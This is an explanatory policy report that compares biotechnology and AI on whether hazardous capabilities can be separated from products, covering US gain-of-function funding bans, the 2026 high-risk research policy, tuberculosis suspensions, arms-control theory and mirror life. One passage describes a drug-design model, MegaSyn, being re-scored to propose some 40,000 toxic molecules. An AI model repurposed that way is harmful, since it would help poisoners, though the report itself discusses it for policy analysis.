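# Can dangerous capabilities be separated from profitable products? Biotechnology and AI compared

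## The claim, and what "separable" means

Biotechnology uses living organisms, or parts of them, to make medicines, crops and industrial materials. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that otherwise take human thought. Both are large industries that also give people new ways to do harm on a scale that worries governments. A laboratory that studies viruses could create a more dangerous one, and an AI system that writes software could also break into it. A government that wants to prevent such harm has to ask how much of the useful industry it would lose. That depends on how much the product depends on the capability that creates the hazard, which varies widely from case to case.

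People who compare the two fields often argue that dangerous capabilities can be separated from profitable products in biology but not in AI. On their account, the most alarming work in biology is a small set of experiments that make pathogens (disease-causing microbes) deadlier or more transmissible. These experiments belong to gain-of-function research, a broad class of work that gives an organism a new or stronger property and is mostly harmless. No company depends on the dangerous experiments for revenue. The scientists who do them work for grants and for credit among their peers, so a government can end much of this work by withdrawing the money, as the United States has done under a policy that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes, with little effect on drug makers. In AI, they argue, the skills that let a system help a chemist, a programmer or an office manager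 would also let it help a poisoner or a burglar. Customers pay for those general skills, so banning the dangerous capability would mean banning the product, a much greater loss than a ban would cause in biology.

No single writer states this whole version, which combines claims from several. The part about money comes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He puts the earnings at stake at "literally trillions of dollars per year" and argues that a prize that large makes any restraint very hard to impose. He calls it untenable to stop the technology, or even to slow it substantially. Only some of his reasons concern products. He also argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and that authoritarian states would carry on if democratic ones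 stopped. Those two points would apply just as well to a cheap weapon with no civilian use. Amodei's company sells the product in question, which is a reason for some caution about his conclusion. He also notes that some AI companies have said they will bear meaningful commercial costs to keep their models from helping bioterrorists, which is in some tension with that conclusion.

*Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong that came out of a 2025 research fellowship, states the entanglement part of the claim most clearly. It compares AI with past attempts to restrict work in cryptography, nuclear physics, chemistry and biology, and concludes that almost all AI research has both good and bad applications. It also considers who funds the research. When the US government paused its funding for gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, laboratories that carried on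 risked losing future grants. A similar pause would have little effect on AI, because private companies do most of the leading American work. Yet the essay ends by recommending an international treaty on AI research, with a monitoring body and trade restrictions on advanced chips for states that don't join. So a person can accept that AI is hard to separate from its hazards and still want to forbid some of it. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the danger, which the argument from cost does not address.

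Other sources cast doubt on the biology half of the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, finds that some AI capabilities useful to a weapons maker are also useful in medical research, which makes it difficult to restrict one use without hampering the other. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), goes further on AI tools that design molecules, finding that their therapeutic outputs overlap strongly, perhaps completely, with the risky ones, "tightly entangling the risks with the benefits". A drug-discovery program needs some ability to recognise poisons in order to avoid them. One such program, MegaSyn, normally proposes molecules that act on a disease and marks them down for toxicity. When its developers changed the scoring to reward toxicity, it proposed some 40,000 candidates that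 it rated as highly toxic. This evidence doesn't concern laboratory experiments on live viruses, which may still be as unprofitable as people say, so "biology" is too broad a category for the claim.

Some commentators do not draw this contrast. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) treats President Trump's readiness to act against gain-of-function research as a precedent for firmer action on AI. If the argument from cost is sound, the precedent is weak, because acting against that research did not require any industry to give up anything it sold.

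### Terms

Separability is the extent to which one can stop a hazardous activity or capability without losing the valuable products made alongside it. The lead in household paint was separable because manufacturers could remove it and still sell paint, though they had to find another pigment. Joint products are outputs, here one valuable and one hazardous, that come from the same process and cannot be made independently. A wood fire, for example, produces both warmth and smoke. A chimney moves the smoke elsewhere, which is sometimes enough, but the fire still produces it. Dual use means usable for both beneficial and harmful purposes, like a kitchen knife. "Dual use" is the most common of the three terms in policy writing but the least informative, because nearly every technology qualifies. It does not distinguish hazards that can be removed, like lead in paint, from those that cannot, like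 smoke from a wood fire, although the two pose quite different problems for a regulator.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; Anthropic's Claude models are examples. To train one, developers have a program predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and computer code, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, after each error. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Further training, with examples of good answers and rewards for finished tasks, turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Skills such as chemistry and programming are mixed together in the same weights, rather than built as separate components that an engineer could later remove. This is the technical basis for the claim that AI's hazards can't be separated from its products.

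Companies bring these models to market in two main ways. Many keep the weights on their own servers and charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Hosting the models lets these companies monitor customers' requests and refuse some of them. Others publish the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can run the "open-weight" model, and the developer can no longer control what people do with it.

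### Four places where hazard and product can part

Whether a hazard can be separated from a product depends on where the separation is made. One possible place is the research. If the dangerous result requires an experiment that no product needs, a funder can stop that experiment and let the laboratory's other work continue. The nearest equivalent in AI is for a developer to leave hazardous material out of the training data.

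Separation can also occur in the finished object, meaning the organism, the toxin or the weights. It depends on whether the object that does the good can also do the harm. A weakened virus in a vaccine is a different object from the wild virus that causes the disease, and a country can stock one without the other. By contrast, a model that helps a student find out why a laboratory procedure failed has the same weights whoever is asking.

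When a product is both useful and dangerous, the seller can still choose who buys it, as pharmacists have long done with strong painkillers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), on AI systems that carry out scientific work, recommends verifying users and their purposes before granting access, and aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of science. The experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised also favoured access controls, as one layer alongside safeguards inside the models and checks on orders for custom-made DNA. Restricting access does not remove the hazard, and it works only while someone can and does enforce it, so it cannot be used for models whose weights have been published.

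How much revenue depends on a capability is a separate question from whether it can be removed. A company may be unable to remove a dangerous skill from its product yet earn almost nothing from the few requests that use it, so refusing them costs little. In other cases, engineers could easily remove a capability, but it is the main reason customers buy the product. The companies Amodei mentions are willing to lose some sales to block help with bioweapons, so they evidently expect that loss to be bearable. This does not mean they would accept losing their programming business.

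A dangerous capability can be separable from a product at one of these points but not at another. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes some general-purpose models that developers trained without the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. This separation did not last, because the weights were open and other people later trained the models further on those sequences, though for beneficial purposes. This matters more because most biological AI tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A strong poison that is also a medicine shows the opposite pattern. Chemists cannot split it into a harmless part and a harmful one, but a prescription and a small dose separate the two uses fairly well.

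### What other governments can see

Even when nobody would miss a hazard, each country that agrees to give it up also has to know whether the others have done so. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked why states have limited some weapons by treaty and not others. For each of twenty-four technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times, they rated two properties.

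The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an outside observer can tell the harmful use of a technology from the harmless one. Vaynman and Volpe apply it to military and civilian uses. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge a technology's distinguishability by its physical features, how far military and civilian development follow the same path, where and how states deploy the result, and how fast someone could convert the civilian version. When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs more monitoring, through either better intelligence or on-site inspections.

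Integration is how deeply a technology is built into the civilian economy and military organisations. It determines what else inspectors would see besides what they came to inspect. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the host's tanks or car industry, but one counting battleships at a shipyard may learn a great deal about other military vessels and commercial ships. The more widely a technology is used, the more secrets each inspection exposes, and the less willing states are to allow inspections.

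| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for a treaty: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Modest prospects, with monitoring from outside or limited inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow activity: production of nuclear material | Worst prospects: anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

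Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone", because a treaty there needs close inspection that states cannot safely allow. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. Three rounds of talks failed in about ten years. A technology can also move out of this corner. Plans for a freeze on long-range missiles collapsed in 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had become a different kind of machine. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections,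 and agreements followed.

The table seems to contradict the argument from cost. That argument treated biology as the easy case, but the table puts it in the worst corner, with drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe write in their appendix that biological weapons have always been a niche, which armies left to small special units and in some countries abandoned as useless. Civilian biotechnology, on the other hand, has spread through medicine and industry; by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. The equipment a pharmaceutical company uses to make its products can also produce biological warfare agents, and research on an infectious disease looks much the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or an attack.

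The two views are compatible because obeying a ban can be easy even when checking that others obey it is hard. An activity can have no commercial value and still use the same rooms, machines and training as one that does. A state can then give it up without commercial loss, but to confirm that a neighbour has done the same, it must look inside the neighbour's drug industry. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows both effects. States agreed not to develop or possess these weapons, in part because the United States saw little military value in them and had already decided to end its own programme. But the treaty has no inspections, later talks to add them failed, and the Soviet Union broke it in secret. Vaynman and Volpe count the case as only moderate support for their theory, which had predicted that a treaty was nearly impossible.

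The framework fits chemical weapons less well. They receive the same ratings as biological weapons: hard to distinguish, of niche use to armies, and closely related to products used throughout industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the state of the two industries. Chemical manufacturing was mature and already heavily regulated at home, it had few secrets left worth stealing, and governments persuaded the companies to let inspectors in. Biotechnology firms depended on new discoveries and opposed inspections. The deciding factor seems to have been how much money depended on secrecy. This explanation is plausible but made after the event, and no one in 1990 could have predicted from the ratings alone which treaty would include inspections.

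They forecast that AI will be difficult on both counts. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and they expect states to refuse access to that code because so much else will run on similar software. They suggest agreements about behaviour instead of capabilities, but concede that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. This is an extrapolation, because AI is not one of the twenty-four technologies in their data. It also concerns treaties between rivals. A government that inspects its own companies does not give their secrets to an adversary, and domestic law can reach places that a treaty cannot, though it does not stop foreign competitors.

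### "Ban" and "regulation"

In this report, a ban is a rule that forbids an activity, or the possession of a thing, whatever precautions people take. Regulation lets the activity continue on conditions, such as tests before release, licences, checks on customers or a duty to report accidents. A ban on public funding is weaker than a full ban because it leaves privately funded work legal.

Proposals for AI regulation can be quite strict. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill people if badly designed or operated. He wants outside testing for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, and the government could block a model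 that presented unacceptable risks. Blocking one model because it failed a test is still regulation in the sense used here. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that harsher measures may then be necessary.

One law can combine the two approaches. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons outright and sorts chemicals into three schedules, each with its own disclosure rules. *Restricting dangerous research* describes these as substances with few or no uses outside weaponry, substances with small civilian uses, and substances with major civilian uses. The essay tries the same scheme on AI, with automated cyberattack weapons in the top tier and personalised advertising in the bottom one, but largely abandons it because almost everything would fall in the middle. It favours sorting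 research by level of risk instead.

Regulation is also harder to distinguish from a ban when there is no product. Drug companies accept a review process that typically takes seven to eight years, by Amodei's figure, because they may have something to sell at the end. A virologist who faced a comparable burden to publish one paper would probably choose another subject.

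## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The argument from cost rests on the claims that few experiments enhance pathogens and that no industry needs them. Both claims hold up well for the experiments that first caused alarm. Since 2025, however, US officials have applied the label "dangerous gain-of-function research" to a much wider set of projects, many of them on tuberculosis. The losses from a ban now depend largely on which projects officials include in that category.

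### From bird flu experiments to a funding ban

Bird flu circulates among wild water birds and poultry. In 1997, a strain called H5N1 passed directly from birds to people at live poultry markets in Hong Kong and caused a deadly outbreak, but there was no evidence that it spread between people. Virologists wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, scientists announced in 2011 that they had made a bird flu virus in the laboratory that could pass between mammals. The resulting controversy led H5N1 researchers to pause their work voluntarily.

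*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, presents the argument that understanding how a pathogen could change may help scientists predict changes in nature and help health services prepare. The argument against such experiments is that an enhanced virus could escape by accident, or someone could release it on purpose, and cause a pandemic that would not otherwise have happened.

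In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that officials expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. In 2016 a federal advisory board proposed extra oversight for the small subset of gain-of-function work that could produce a highly transmissible and virulent pathogen. A review system replaced the pause in 2017. Before the Department of Health and Human Services could fund a proposal to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a departmental panel had to weigh the risks and benefits. The term refers to a pathogen that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent, and that could spread widely and make many people seriously ill.

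The COVID-19 pandemic renewed attention to the subject, as did concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that had altered bat viruses. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the Biden administration's response, a policy that sent more experiments to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. That policy relied on oversight, but in May 2025 an executive order from President Trump told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a stricter policy. In June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), which funds most of the research at issue here, announced that it would end support for such work by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. The notice's definition, as reproduced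 in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covers research on an agent "with the potential to cause disease by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility".

### How small the niche is

The 2017 framework gives the narrowest count. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the HHS preparedness office (ASPR), lists four projects that the panel has reviewed since the framework began.

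Two of the projects studied how bird flu viruses spread, one through the air and the other among mammals. Both had passed NIH's scientific review in 2013 and received funding, but because of the 2014 pause, the scientists had to spend the money on other research within the same grants. The panel reviewed the projects in 2018 and approved them with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It concluded that no feasible, safer method would answer the same questions equally well. NIH released the money in 2019, and its support for both projects has since ended.

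In 2019 the panel considered a programme of influenza research and surveillance centres, only part of which involved enhanced pathogens. It rejected that part, and NIH funded the rest. A fourth project, which came to the panel in 2024, was mainly enhancement work. The panel rejected it too, and NIH funded none of it. So the framework allowed two enhancement projects to go ahead. NIH was no longer supporting either when the government announced its ban.

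This record supports the claim that a funder can separate the hazard from most of the surrounding research. The influenza centres continued without their enhancement work, and the laboratories affected by the 2014 pause found other uses for their grants. But the panel's finding about alternatives shows that the specific knowledge those two projects sought did depend on the dangerous experiments.

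Four may be an undercount, because the panel saw only the projects that a funding agency sent it. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS adopt standard terms so that staff would identify such proposals consistently, and HHS had not done so by December 2025.

The 2025 suspensions covered many more projects. NIH suspended more than 40 awards that July, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an organisation that campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, also sent the White House a letter, later obtained by the journal *Science*, that listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. A later *Science* report, published in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), gives the number of suspended projects as 40 and adds that NIH afterwards paused at least several more.

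The panel under the 2017 framework examined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, whereas the 2025 lists contain projects that might meet a broader definition and that officials had not yet judged. The 212 awards are therefore not necessarily all attempts to make a pathogen more dangerous. The number of affected projects rose about fiftyfold between the two counts because of the broader definition and the way officials applied it, with no sign that scientists had started to do more of this research.

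All of these counts are small compared with the public research budget. Congress gave NIH about $48.5 billion for the year, according to The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay “DEI” Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026). To get a sense of scale, suppose each award cost $1 million a year. The 40 suspended awards would then account for less than 0.1 percent of that budget, and all 212 for about 0.4 percent.

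Biotechnology's revenue would be the other natural measure, but the total depends on whether one counts only medicines made in living cells or also engineered crops, industrial enzymes and laboratory supplies. The share of that revenue that comes from enhanced pathogens matters more to the argument from cost, and there is no good evidence that this share is more than zero. All the projects the panel reviewed came through NIH. The three whose titles are public concerned influenza, and ASPR's account of them mentions no company or product.

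However, nobody has a reliable count of the privately funded work. GAO has repeatedly recommended that one federal body assess the combined risk from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including privately funded ones, but no such body existed at the end of 2025. A company may be doing experiments of this kind as a step towards a drug or vaccine. No firm is known to sell a product of this research, but one might be doing so unnoticed, although a product that earned a lot of money would be hard to overlook.

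### What the 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released by the White House on 28 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the older guidance behind the HHS panel. The policy describes the change as a shift from lists to risk. The 2014 pause named three groups of viruses, while the new policy covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment.

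Research on such an agent counts as DGOF research if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes the creation of mirror organisms;
2. interfering with a useful immune response to the agent, or with a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
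4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species it infects, or which tissues within the body;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. producing or rebuilding an agent that has been eradicated or has died out, such as the influenza virus of 1918.

The other condition is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Without this condition, the list would cover a great deal of routine biology, including some commercial work. For instance, companies alter viruses to enter particular human cells and deliver a gene or attack a tumour. The drafters define the harm as a substantially negative effect on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Their examples are an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system no longer works properly,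 and a loss of trade in an important farm product. The harm can also come from information, so a finding that would help someone else build a dangerous agent may count. The definition does not specify how likely the harm has to be.

Research that meets both conditions cannot receive federal money. A separate category, "potential DGOF research", covers projects for which one of the seven outcomes and serious harm are possible but less certain. Experts must see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome, so one that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. These projects may go ahead after an independent body has reviewed them and recommended changes to keep them out of the prohibited category.

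The scientist who leads a project must first state in writing whether the work could make a pathogen more dangerous. If it possibly could, the scientist and a committee at the university or company weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, they must also send the review body a full plan for avoiding the dangerous outcome. The body is supposed to reply within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no such concern. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly makes a pathogen more dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. If the problem isn't recognised and reported, the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

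The policy makes some allowance for medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and tests against a biological threat, but the extent of that allowance is unclear. According to its opening pages, the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. Under the footnote to the definition, however, officials are to weigh a project's contribution to countermeasures against its possible harm to society, so a vaccine project's benefit counts in its favour but does not automatically exempt it. Research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security can receive a faster review, normally within 30 days, if its potential benefits exceed its risks.

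The policy is less like a pure ban than its title suggests, because officials decide what counts as DGOF research partly by weighing benefits against risks, as regulators normally do. Once they classify research as DGOF, no precaution makes it eligible for federal money.

The prohibition does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design a new agent, unless the work involves a country or institution of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, so the policy leaves most work on AI models for biology unrestricted.

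The prohibition also applies only to federal funding. Any institution, including a corporation, that receives federal money for the life sciences must screen all its work in the field and report each year any DGOF or potential DGOF research it does with other money. The policy strongly encourages such institutions to stop privately funded DGOF research but does not require them to. A company that takes no federal money has no duty to report, although ignoring the rules may harm its chances of getting federal contracts later. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. They also promise that agencies will treat the annual reports as proprietary business information where appropriate, so they evidently expect some of this work to have commercial value. The reports could provide the missing count of private research,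 at least for institutions that also take public money.

The guidance meant to settle the details has been slow to arrive. The policy sets two deadlines for it, 120 days in one section and 180 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) both give the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November 2026, or on 25 November if counted from the day of release. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the agency's own requirements as still to come. By early December there was no clear sign that the guidance had appeared, although an agency may have issued it without attracting much notice. The delay matters to the scientists on the 2025 list because NIH will lift the suspension only when both the guidance and the review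 body are in place.

### Tuberculosis and the edge of the category

Tuberculosis projects make up about half of the suspended awards. Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 of them, more than early press reports had listed. In most of these projects, scientists look for the genes that allow the bacterium to resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. In others, they try to weaken the bacterium. NIH classified 12 of the 22 under resistance to treatment, the third outcome in the list above.

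Treatment Action Group argues that this misdescribes the research. Drug-resistant tuberculosis already exists, and the bacterium has had thousands of years to adapt to humans. The group says the suspended studies investigate abilities that the bacterium has already acquired in nature, with techniques that laboratories have used for decades under existing safety rules. It also weighs the risk of an accident against the harm the disease does now, citing 1.3 million deaths in a year and more than 10 million people who fell ill.

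Such a study would probably meet the first condition of the 2026 definition easily. Producing a strain that a useful antibiotic no longer kills is one of the seven outcomes, even if the scientists' aim was to defeat resistance. It is less clear that the study would meet the harm condition. According to the *Science* report in Huxiu, scientists do not generally think that tuberculosis could cause the kind of dangerous epidemic the policy is meant to prevent, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Treatment might fail against a resistant strain, but the strain would still spread slowly. A careful reviewer might reasonably release most of these projects and hold back a few that would create resistance to the last effective drugs.

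NIH paused projects in 2025 without applying a careful test, and its leaders have explained why. According to an agency statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH had asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list every project that could fall under the executive order. The staff drew up the list, then cut it down to the projects they judged really dangerous. Memoli ordered them to submit the whole list. The agency said that the pause was temporary and that a final decision on each project would follow under the new White House policy.

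Treatment Action Group gives an opposing account of the same episode. Citing the Washington Post, it reports that Memoli overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether the staff had the authority to make that judgement, and on whether it is reasonable to stop a project before assessing it. A short pause would have done limited damage, even across many projects. But more than a year after the suspensions, NIH had still not set the requirements it needed to start clearing projects, and laboratories have to pay salaries during such a delay.

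Tuberculosis is one odd inclusion, and antibody research is another. According to the *Science* report, some of the suspended projects study the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and do not use pathogens directly. It is hard to see how this work could create a more dangerous agent, so its inclusion suggests that officials searched broadly, perhaps by topic, and did not examine each experiment.

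The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has led the professional opposition. ASM (2025) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations to object that the suspensions were slowing the development of treatments and diagnostic tests. It later complained that the final policy's categories were too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a prohibition on research to "detect, prevent, and treat illness". He welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. ASM has a stake in the outcome because it represents the people whose grants are at risk, but the tuberculosis and antibody projects support its complaint about breadth.

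A separate objection is that scientists will avoid lawful research because they cannot tell in advance where it will lead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in the *Science* report that researchers do experiments because they don't know the results. She believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. There is no direct evidence of this motive, but the penalties could still have that effect. The easiest course for scientists is to avoid borderline projects, because declaring one brings extra paperwork and a review of up to three months, while failing to recognise a dangerous result may mean losing five years of funding.

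Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, answers the critics by pointing to the independent review body. Previously, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether it needed special scrutiny, and he argued in the Wall Street Journal that agencies should not assess their own work. The history of the HHS panel gives this argument some support, because an outsider cannot tell whether the panel received only four referrals because dangerous proposals were rare or because the funders seldom looked for them.

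Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments in his field, welcomes the policy's breadth in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He approves of its ban on reviving the 1918 virus and on bird flu experiments like those of 2011. He also defends its grey zone of "potential" research, because no list can anticipate everything that biologists will try. This is the strongest reason for a definition based on risk, since a list of named viruses, though easy to follow, would not cover a dangerous microbe that nobody had thought to include.

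The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has for years called for tighter controls, so his doubts are more telling than ASM's. He cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* includes an extract of the *Science* story in which he says the ways officials could apply the finished policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under the same text, a lenient reviewer could decide that an experiment on an influenza virus had only a modest chance of increasing transmission and that its benefits for vaccines were large, while a strict one could stop any study of antibiotic resistance.

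Clearer criteria would help with both problems. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt an objective, transparent procedure with defined criteria for what counts as DGOF research. Criteria that considered how fast an agent spreads and whether doctors can treat it would exclude most tuberculosis research but include work on transmissible bird flu. Hard cases would remain, but probably far fewer than 212.

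### What the experiments have contributed

The harm a ban does also depends on what the forbidden research would have achieved. GAO concluded in its 2026 report that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease. It found broad consensus on the dangers of this research, but not on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments, including those for COVID-19.

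The evidence behind these conclusions is thin. The literature search for 2019 to 2024 found only eleven relevant sources, seven of them commentaries. The auditors added seven policy reports and documents from the same period, an independent study from 2016, and interviews with eight experts whose views they do not present as representative. The lack of agreement after such a search shows that supporters of the research have not produced a conclusive example of its usefulness to vaccine makers, despite more than a decade of argument, but it does not prove that the research was useless to them.

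Benefits are hard to trace partly because basic research rarely leads straight to a product. A vaccine developer may draw on hundreds of earlier findings about a virus, and it is often impossible to know what would have happened without a particular one. GAO also used a wide definition that includes any change to a microbe's traits that could increase the risk of illness or death in humans. A benefit from an ordinary experiment within that definition is not evidence that more dangerous experiments, such as making bird flu transmissible, are beneficial.

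The claimed benefit for surveillance is that if scientists know which genetic changes would let a bird virus spread among mammals, health agencies can look for those changes in samples from farms and markets and respond sooner. This works only if the changes found in the laboratory are among those that arise in nature, someone collects enough samples to notice them, and governments act on the warning. If any of these steps failed, the knowledge would have little practical use, but the experiment would be just as risky. However, the HHS panel examined two such projects in detail and found no safer way to answer their questions.

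Some hospital specialists regard the research as part of disease prevention. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a medical centre in California, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding completely "undermines our primary defense". Brenna Doran, a consultant in the same field, asked what gap in the existing safeguards another review committee would fill. Both spoke generally about preparedness, and neither named an outbreak that an enhanced pathogen had helped anyone prevent or control.

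The balance of risk and benefit differs between the central and borderline cases in this category. Experiments that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily put millions of people at risk, and their practical benefit is disputed. Very few have been done, and the government could forbid them with little harm to industry or other research. A study of drug resistance in tuberculosis, a borderline case, carries a much smaller risk of an epidemic and addresses a problem that doctors already face.

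The tuberculosis suspensions also show a weakness in how the argument from cost measures loss. Research on a disease can be worth a great deal to patients and almost nothing to a company, especially when many of those patients are too poor to pay much for a drug. If officials count only lost revenue, halting the 22 tuberculosis awards appears to cost nothing, just as halting a bird flu experiment does. The government could act so easily because no industry had much money at stake. It could withdraw its own money without legislation, and the organised opposition came from scientific societies and patient groups instead of major corporations.

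## Mirror organisms: a ban before there is a product

Governments tried to stop the bird flu experiments after scientists had already done them. Nobody has yet made a mirror organism, and some of the scientists who had hoped to make one were among the first to argue against it. No company sells anything that depends on such an organism, so companies would lose little from a ban. But companies do sell medicines that contain mirror molecules, and research on those molecules shares some tools with research on mirror organisms. Scientists agree much more on whether to make the organism than on whether to restrict the earlier steps toward it, some of which may one day be profitable.

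### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Life on Earth uses one form of each molecule almost exclusively: left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. Handedness matters because molecules in the body act on one another by fitting together. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose, but their bodies cannot use it, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a 2026 conference on the subject.

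A mirror molecule is the mirror image of a molecule that life normally uses. A mirror organism would be made entirely of mirror molecules and able to reproduce. The first would most plausibly be a bacterium. Two signatories of the 2024 scientific warning about mirror life wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years. At the time, chemists could not make all the necessary parts, and no one had built even an ordinary living bacterium from non-living material. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, or alive in the usual sense, but it suggests that the shorter estimates deserve some attention.

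### Why the scientists changed their minds

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes their enthusiasm for mirror bacteria. Building one might reveal how cells work, and the bacteria might then serve as factories for mirror drugs. The foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to the University of California, San Diego and Yale University (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

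Some people had larger commercial hopes for mirror life, although no product existed. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) describes the enthusiasm of George Church and Ed Regis, whose book *Regenesis* presented mirror life as a system that would not affect other organisms and that industry could use to make things without the infections that ruin ordinary cultures.

No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting, according to John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who was there. Biosecurity researchers raised the doubts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to study the danger with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman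 consulted other specialists, who could not reassure him either. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 funding. The group could not disprove the claim, and Adamala halted her research on mirror cells, ZME Science reported.

The group published its conclusions in *Science* that December. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, had 38 signatories, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Glass and Church both signed it.

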